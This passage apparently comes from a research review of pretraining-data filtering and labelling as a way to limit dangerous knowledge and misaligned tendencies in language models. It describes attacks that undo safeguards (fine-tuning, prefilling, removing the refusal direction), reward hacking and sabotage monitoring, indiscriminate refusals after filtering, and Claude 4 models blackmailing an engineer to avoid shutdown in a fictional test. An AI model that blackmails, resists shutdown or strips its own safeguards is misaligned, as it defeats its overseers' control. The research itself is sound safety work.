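*Deep Ignorance* pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from the web, and a final mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens added scientific papers and worked examples. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in mid-training. A milder filter passed these documents to a classifier, which could keep some of them. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

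To avoid testing for real weapons knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but closely related to what a bioweapon maker would need to know.

A model can beat chance on this test without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, completion, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability after the question.

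| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

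The filtered models did about as well as guessing on completion questions, but on multiple-choice questions they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, which can help rule out wrong options, and some from clues that the researchers failed to remove.

Filtering barely changed general ability, measured as the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The apparent gains are probably noise and come mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

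The researchers also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both models improved by about 2 points on the weapons-related questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. Real ignorance is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap.

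However, the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. A filter that keeps a weak model from learning the material might let through enough for a stronger one to learn it.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a safeguard in an open-weight model has to survive deliberate attempts to undo it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers could reliably undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred training steps. Its researchers attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subjects. Models whose pretraining data had been filtered were substantially more resistant than models protected only after pretraining.

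The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

By contrast, the refusals of the safety-filtered model in the previous section weakened after training on school mathematics. Harmless training can damage a refusal or a circuit breaker because the model still has the ability that the safeguard suppresses. A model whose training data excluded the subject lacks that ability, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

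How much protection this gives depends on how hard that teaching is. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 could probably run thousands more. Its researchers expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the benchmark and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers in that data came from PubMed, a public database, so most of the cost is for experts to judge which papers matter and what to ask about them.

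The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They used a language model to rewrite the weapons-related papers with invented details, then added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the removed subjects. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, without giving them a consistent set of wrong beliefs.

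### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using such information even when it was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also made the models more resistant to prompts with worked examples. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

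This is a serious limit for a model with a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a person who can use the same tool could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. That argument holds best for a single, easily found fact and is weaker for current agents, which can read many papers and explain them to somebody who couldn't follow them alone.

The same limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give the filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology when a vetted researcher is using the model, and withhold the database from everyone else.

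### Removing words instead of documents

Sensitive information is often scattered through harmless documents. For example, a travel memoir might include two sentences on treating malaria. A document filter has to keep the whole memoir or delete it, whereas a token filter can remove just the medical words.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of a corpus of educational web pages and found that most documents mixed medical text with other text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical, so it discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical text in the documents it kept.

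They tried two kinds of token filtering. Let mₜ be 1 if token t is medical and 0 if it isn't. A language model normally learns by minimising its prediction error over every token. In loss masking, the medical tokens drop out of the sum:

loss = −Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

The model still reads the medical words as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, the developer also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

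Labelling single words is difficult because their meaning depends on context. "Virus", for example, may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool to break down another model's activations into thousands of features, and picked out 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This took too much computation to do for the whole corpus, so they trained a small classifier on a labelled sample. When they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

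### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical articles. They converted the difference into computing power. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with the computation C spent on training as

L(C) = k · C^(−α)

where k and α are constants. A filtered model trained with computation C₁ reaches some loss on medical text. The curve then gives the smaller amount C₂ with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is C₁ / C₂.

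An unfiltered model could have matched the largest models trained with document filtering at predicting medical text using about 1/30 of their training computation. To match the largest models trained with token removal, it would have needed less than 1/7,000.

A large slowdown can reflect a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11% (α = 0.05). A 30-fold slowdown then means the loss is about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means it is about 56% higher.

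The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford trained each model on the amount of text that makes the best use of computation. That amount grows with model size, so computation rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that estimate, the largest model used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would lie outside this range and require extending the curve beyond the models they trained.

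Other tests support the result. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the most closely related subject, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the models answered consumers' health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers ten to twenty times rarer, and document filtering had a smaller effect. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

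Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

The researchers also retrained the models on medical text to see how easily an attacker could restore the lost ability. They compared them with a model treated with a leading method of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. At the largest size, restoring the ability took 1.5 times as much medical text in the document-filtered model as in the unlearned one, and 13 times as much in the model trained with token removal. However, larger models recovered with less text in proportion to their original training, so the protection may be easier to undo in a leading model than you would expect from these multiples.

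### Refusing questions about a missing subject

*Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle whether an ignorant model handles dangerous requests well, because its models weren't trained as assistants and had no refusals to test. Rathi and Radford did test this, using their largest model and repeating the refusal training three times.

Token removal doubled the rate of correct refusals, while document filtering made the model refuse indiscriminately. With loss masking, the model refused correctly slightly less often than with no filtering, and it did not refuse ordinary requests. So token removal's advantage depended on hiding the medical words completely.

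The bad result for document filtering is less robust than the good result for token removal. In a second version of the test, the models only had to produce a single refusal marker instead of writing a sentence. Token removal still worked best, but the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model. Its indiscriminate refusals in the first version may have come partly from having to write them out.

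The linear probe results described earlier also need qualifying. Filtered models were slightly worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford used only their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, to test whether probes could tell neurology from infectious disease. At that size, the token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered and document-filtered ones.

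This gap might also narrow in larger models. Until someone repeats the neurology test on them, it is weak evidence that a filtered model permanently loses the ability to make finer distinctions.

### Knowledge and propensity

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text weakened a model's ability to recognise it, and the model trained only on the safest documents was slightly easier to attack. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to reconcile such results with its own success. It distinguishes knowledge, the precise facts a model learns from a small part of its training data, from propensities, tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. It suggests that filtering can remove knowledge but does not reliably prevent a propensity, because a model can act on one without precise information.

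Any model that can write fluent English has the vocabulary to insult somebody, but a protocol for altering a virus requires many correct details that a model can't get from fluency alone.

If this is correct, filtering should work against a harm when the harm requires exact information and that information is hard to work out from the remaining training data. The invented drug world in the previous section met the first condition but not the second, because each harmless statement about a side effect also contained the harmful fact.

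*Deep Ignorance* offers this explanation as speculation. The retest of two models from *Safety Pretraining* fits it, but those models were about a quarter of the size of the biology models and used different data, filters and training. A much better test would be to remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and dangerous biology from another, train the same kind of model on each, and attack both in the same way, but nobody has done this yet.

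The distinction is also not clean, because many harms involve both. A convincing fraud takes some knowledge of how banks check payments, but also a willingness to deceive and a good sense of what people will believe. The theory makes no obvious prediction for such cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model that has seen hardly any medical words can learn to recognize them and refuse whenever they appear, but toxic text rarely gives such a simple cue.

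The two explanations are about different abilities and could both be true. The distinction between knowledge and propensity is about whether a filtered model can do the harm, while the one between familiar and unfamiliar words is about whether it can tell which requests to refuse.

If unfamiliarity drives the refusals, a model will probably fail to refuse medical questions in everyday language, such as one from a person whose chest feels tight and whose left arm hurts. It will probably also refuse harmless questions about any other subject that the developer removed. Rathi and Radford draw a similar conclusion, that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects at once. A model kept ignorant of both medicine and explosives, for example, might be unable to answer questions about one while refusing the other.

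The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The probe results fit the explanation, but they don't show that the models use unfamiliarity when they refuse. Asking questions that contain invented words would test this more directly. If the explanation is right, the models should refuse many of these questions.

A developer could remove every slur from the training corpus and leave the surrounding text in place. The theory predicts that the model would react strongly to slurs because they would be unfamiliar. But it would react the same way whether a stranger used a slur as an insult, a newspaper quoted it or a victim complained about it, since it would have learned nothing about how people use the word. That might be acceptable for a model that only has to avoid repeating slurs, but the model would be a poor moderator.

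### Hacking skills that survived a filter

Breaking into software takes exact technical knowledge, so it might seem a good target for filtering. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release with open weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

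*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's disclosures. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as it scaled up post-training. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%.

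The filter therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still usually succeeded. The previous model, Kimi K3, had a success rate of 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes a lot of ordinary programming skill. A model that can read a large program, understand how it handles memory and fix its errors already has much of what an attacker needs. The knowledge is precise, but it doesn't come only from a small set of hacking texts, so the second condition for successful filtering isn't met.

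Timing may also have mattered. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and the company removed security data from the later stages of training. Whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining probably remained. Rathi and Radford found that starting a filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the effect of late filtering from that of security's overlap with ordinary programming, so it doesn't show how well a filter would work if a developer applied it from the beginning.

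The result is still useful because few developers publish a comparison with and without a filter for a model this capable. But it comes from an internal test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they can download only the filtered version.

### What other developers disclose

*Deep Ignorance* reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they checked that it worked. OpenAI also described extensive attempts to retrain its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, but didn't give the number of examples or steps, which makes its results hard to compare with others.

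Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 filtering experiment by Anthropic researchers as evidence that a good document filter can suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment doesn't show which filters Anthropic uses for the Claude models it sells.

Screening the corpus used in *Deep Ignorance* took only about a day and a half on 80 processors, so computing requirements are unlikely to hold developers back. Deciding how much legitimate knowledge to give up is harder.

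### What patients and defenders lose

The loss of knowledge was obvious in the medical experiment. Before refusal training, Rathi and Radford asked their chat models how adults usually get botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. The unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The document-filtered model confused botulism with other kinds of food poisoning. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal listed cell division.

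None of these models answered "I don't know". An attacker gains nothing from an uninformed answer, but a patient may be misled by it. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data therefore needs to teach the model to recognise that the subject is missing, and the refusal experiment suggests that token removal can make this easier.

Defenders against biological attack need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so it would catch many papers by people who prevent or treat disease. The researchers deliberately removed too much, to avoid missing dangerous papers.

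Their own classifier gives a rough idea of the excess. The word list flagged 8.4% of pretraining documents. The combined filter removed only 0.94% when the classifier's cut-off was 0.5, which means it scored some part of each removed document as more likely than not to be weapons-related. By that standard, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the strictest filter deleted were probably harmless. But the classifier makes mistakes too, and a developer worried about a pandemic may reasonably prefer a much lower cut-off.

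The standard tests would mostly miss this loss. To check that its filtered models still knew ordinary biology, *Deep Ignorance* used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the weapons-related test. That choice makes sense for measuring side effects on unrelated knowledge. But a vaccine developer works in the area left out, and the paper didn't test whether its models could still help with such work.

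Moonshot made the opposite choice with cyberattacks and kept much of the model's skill. According to Maier, the company argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so releasing it wouldn't extend what attackers could already do. The second argument is a reasonable one about the added risk from a single release, but it holds only if those closed models are as easy to misuse as one that anybody can download and retrain.

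Rathi and Radford also suggest that a company that controls access to its models could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Since filtering has most of its effect early in pretraining, they expect that a developer could make the second model by training the first on the missing subject, using much less compute than starting again. An attacker who obtained the filtered weights could try the same thing, but would still need a lot of compute.

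## Removing text about misbehaving AI

*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering training data can remove knowledge from a model but does not reliably remove tendencies. However, one tendency, misalignment, may come directly from the training data. An AI is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. A chatbot in effect writes what an AI assistant would say next, and much of the text about AI in its training data is science fiction in which machines turn on people, or research about models that deceive their developers. The chatbot may then behave like the AIs in that text, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

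If training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave, removing that text should make it behave better. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner says the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

### Filtering AI out of the web

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training, varying only the text about AI.

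The researchers used a word list to find text about misbehaving AI. They removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or a combination such as "robot" with "kills". They designed the list to catch all 230 documents about hostile AIs and similar beings in a labelled sample, and accepted many false alarms. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data, including a mid-training news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics. The filtered model was therefore trained on less text about AI of any kind. The researchers replaced the lost text by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus.

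For other versions, the researchers had language models write about 15 million news articles, papers, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in about half of them and badly in the rest. Each of these two sets made up about 1% of the training text of the model that received it.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, and the added documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, using scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO,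 and the post-trained models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
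| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

### What the filter achieved by itself

Filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. After post-training, these reductions shrank to 6 and 8 points. Removing text still changed a propensity, which counts against a strict reading of the claim in *Deep Ignorance*.

The effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pulls the rate towards 50% because every question appeared in both orders. If a model with a rate of 31% started picking the first option automatically on a fifth of the questions, its rate would rise to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31%, or about 35%. That would explain about 4 of the 14 points. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so how much the rates would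 vary between runs is unknown.

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. It cut the rate on the article questions from 45% to 9% without any filtering. With those examples included, filtering made little difference. It lowered the rate after post-training from 9% to 7%, but when the models had no instruction about how to behave, the filtered one did slightly worse (16% against 13%). Tice and colleagues concluded that filtering was not worth the effort in their setting.

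Adding bad examples raised the rate to 51% before post-training, as the theory predicts, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as 4chan posts made toxicity easier to suppress. However, when they added the bad examples only in mid-training, the rate after post-training was 42%, worse than with no added examples. They have no clear explanation for why the timing matters so much.

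These changes did not reduce general ability much. Average scores on seven standard tests after post-training were 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one with good examples throughout. The last model's largest losses were 11 points each on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. None of the seven tests was specifically about AI, so they are a poor measure of what the filtered model no longer knew.

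Two facts limit what can be concluded from the 9%. First, the added documents closely resembled the test, and even the textbook questions had the same format and similar themes. The benefit was much smaller when Tice and colleagues instead used 5,219 rewritten classics, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion. Second, ordinary training can also produce a low rate. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, picked the misaligned action on 8% of the article questions without training on any of these documents.

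### Whether a filtered model can recognise misbehaviour

A model trained without text about deceptive AI may fail to recognise deception in itself or in another model. Developers use language models to monitor AI agents, and a monitor has to recognise sabotage. Filtering could also do harm during reinforcement learning, when a model may discover reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of completing the task as intended. A model trained on text about reward hacking has some basis for treating it as cheating, but without that text it may learn that its developers want it. A filtered model would also be less useful to people who study these problems.

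Tice and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that their filtered model was "likely ignorant" of the considerations involved. But they measured which actions the models picked, not whether the models could spot misbehaviour, and nobody seems to have tested that directly. Because Tice and colleagues have released their models, other researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions records of AI agents at work, some containing sabotage, and compare how many cases each model finds.

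On a personality test given before post-training, the filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Its scores were closer to chance, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on this test.

The researchers also fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All three kinds of advice had this effect on all four models, including the filtered model, which was trained on very little text about evil AI. A model can therefore become misaligned without much of that text. A capable model might also work out without it that avoiding shutdown helps with almost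 any goal.

The best reply to the objection is that good examples can teach the concept without bad ones. The model trained on filtered text plus good examples had a rate of only 4% before post-training, although it had read almost no ordinary text about misbehaving AI. However, many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it. These documents still describe the temptation, so the model wasn't really learning from good behaviour alone. It is also untested whether the model could catch another AI giving in to the temptation.

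### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same amount of the bad documents, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

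On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The pattern did not hold in tests that looked less like the documents. In conversations, including some based on real ChatGPT traffic, models trained on either kind of document usually behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither, and those trained on the bad documents mostly behaved as well as those trained on the good ones. In tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

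OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made misalignment more salient to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more efficiently in later training. If so, a model benefits from reading about misaligned AI, which is the opposite of what the self-fulfilling theory predicts. This is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI didn't train a filtered model. It also added only a small amount of text, late in training.

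Anthropic has had better results with agents. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover agents that use tools (*Teaching Claude Why*). They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

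The researchers left the science fiction in the training data and trained the model further on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so it is harder to object that the training text resembled the test. The result shows that adding stories about well-behaved AIs helps, but it doesn't show whether stories about misbehaving AIs caused the blackmail.

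Kutasov and colleagues also found that explanations mattered more than examples of good conduct. Training on conversations in which the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave lowered misalignment from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate dropped to about 3%. In related work, Anthropic trained models on documents explaining the desired behaviour before fine-tuning them on examples of it. This worked better than fine-tuning alone at every amount of data tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000.

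### Giving the assistant a character from the start

If a model's idea of an assistant forms during pretraining, a developer could try to shape it then. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits appear in a model's activations very early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) acted on this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They define a persona as the traits and values that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. They took every document that a classifier rated as harmful, added an equal amount of harmless text, and had another model insert a short comment into each document. The comments average about 53 tokens and are first-person assessments of the preceding text, based on a written constitution. Each comment follows a marker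 that later also introduces the assistant's replies in chat. About 10% of the training documents received a comment.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested them on moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that somebody has faked trial results for a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting the fraud and hiding it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model that had read comments from the start chose the risky option 18 points less often than an ordinary model. A model that saw the comments only in mid-training did not improve, and neither did one trained with the harmful documents filtered out. The filter targeted harmful text in general, not text about AI, so this is not a replication of the comparison by Tice and colleagues.

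A smaller experiment, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, suggests that the model benefited from learning the harmful text as well as the comments on it. The researchers kept the comments but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents around them, though it could still read those documents as context. Most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared. This is a single run of a small model, but it fits the other evidence that exposure helps.

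It is unclear how much timing matters. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added near the end of training, while Minder and colleagues found that late comments improved resistance to attacks but not choices in moral dilemmas. The advantage of starting early also grew with model size, from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one. OpenAI added its documents late, which might be one reason the effect faded, but its documents were also of a different kind.

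The new character was fragile in some ways. It affected the models' answers to the dilemmas only when the post-training examples were written in the same voice. Further training on chemistry raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 5% safety examples prevented the increase. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that controls refusals, the models trained with comments lost the most resistance to attack. This may be because a clearer internal concept of harm is also easier for an attacker to find and suppress.

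The models trained with comments from the start still did best on the moral dilemmas, both after the chemistry training and after the researchers removed the refusal direction. But the researchers measured those choices from the probabilities the models assigned to two written options. OpenAI's effect also appeared on questions of that kind but disappeared in tests of agents.

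## Keeping sensitive text but labelling it

Minder and colleagues used a form of labelled exposure when they inserted comments into harmful documents. In labelled exposure, the developer keeps sensitive text in training but marks, explains or rewrites it, so that the model learns what abuse or danger looks like without learning to produce such text. The simplest version uses only two labels.

### A marker before every sentence

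In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a method called conditional training. They took 1.95 million documents from the Pile, split them into sentences and scored each sentence for toxicity with Detoxify. They put a "good" marker in front of each sentence that scored below a cut-off and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model learned to predict the markers and sentences as ordinary text.

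When they ran the model, they started it with the good marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, adds that they set the probability of both markers to zero while the model wrote, so it could not switch to the bad marker partway through.

An ordinary model has to infer from the preceding text what kind of sentence comes next. Its prediction is in effect a mixture:

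P(next | text) = P(next | text, good) · P(good | text) + P(next | text, bad) · P(bad | text)

Suppose the next sentence has a 1% chance of being an insult after a good marker and a 20% chance after a bad one. After a polite paragraph, where 2% of next sentences are bad, the chance of an insult is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. After a hostile paragraph, where 60% are bad, it is 12.4%. Inserting the good marker before the model writes the next sentence lowers the chance to 1% in both cases.

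Discrimination-free pricing similarly replaces weights that would otherwise depend on the customer's other features. An insurer needs data on the protected attribute to do this, and the developer of a language model needs examples of abuse labelled as abuse. Both keep the sensitive information in training to limit its influence on the result.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering came second on toxicity, so the main advantage of the markers was probably that the model could learn from all the text. The researchers measured lost ability by how far a model's predictions moved from those of GPT-3. In two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code, filtering moved them furthest.

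The method did not make the model safe against a determined user. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to write prompts meant to provoke abuse, keep the most successful ones and improve on them over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model stayed much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising in the last round. One likely reason is that the hostile prompt is still part of the model's input and can make an insult more probable even after a good marker.

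These models had only 124 million parameters. Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the results, so human readers might have found a smaller improvement.

### Scores and instructions in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used human-readable labels. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. In one version, they put "toxicity: 0.5" before most samples that scored 0.5 or higher and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those that scored below 0.1. In the other, they added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left about two thirds of the samples unlabelled so that the model also learned to handle ordinary text.

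They tested toxic generation with the prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected. With the non-toxic sentence in front of each prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61%, to 0.14. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced that chance by only 17%. But most of the labels' benefit disappeared without the sentence, so the developer has to add it every time the model runs.

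The results for recognising bias are harder to interpret. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave each model 32 worked examples and asked it whether posts were offensive, lewd or deliberately insulting. Models trained with the added sentences did 1.3% better than ordinary ones. Models whose toxic samples had been replaced did 2.5% better, even though their training data contained less abuse. A model trained on data from which whole toxic documents had been removed and not replaced did 8% worse.

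An 8% loss is surprisingly large for a filter that removed 2.5% of the documents, and it comes from a single small model. The gain from replacement also conflicts with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models recognised toxicity less well given the same amount of training. The experiment is good evidence that labels reduce toxic generation, but it doesn't show that they improve recognition.

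### Rewriting the harmful pages

Labelling harmful text does not change the text itself. Maini and colleagues also changed the text, in steps. They began with only the documents that scored 0 for harm.

First, they had a language model rewrite pages with harm scores of 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. The page about a postcard of the Duluth lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why people did it. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They then rewrote those dialogues as educational articles about the ethics of the request.

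Finally, they inserted a warning marker at random places in the unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The marker can also guide the model as it writes. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and calculates how likely each is to produce the marker next. It discards the half most likely to produce it and chooses the most likely text from the rest.

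The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | about 8% |

The scores on general tests barely changed. The total improvement is far larger than the few points that such results vary between fine-tuning runs. How much each step contributed is less certain, because the researchers added the steps in only one order. Moral education, for example, might have helped less if it had come first.

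Li and colleagues, who built the invented medical world, got less favourable results when they tested the model that Maini and colleagues released. They used a prefilling attack, writing the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Without SafeBeam, the model complied with 61% of requests, only slightly less than the 64% for an ordinary model.

Rewriting also failed in the medical world itself, where attacks succeeded 43% of the time during use and 62% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The rewritten sentences called the unsafe outcome dangerous, but the model could evidently still work out which drug caused it.

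### A verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues instead propose safety reflections, which are short verdicts inserted into the training text. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to judge each one. After each passage, they insert the verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, they add the marker that ends a document. In post-training, they add the same kind of verdicts to the example answers and start each answer with a verdict on the user's request.

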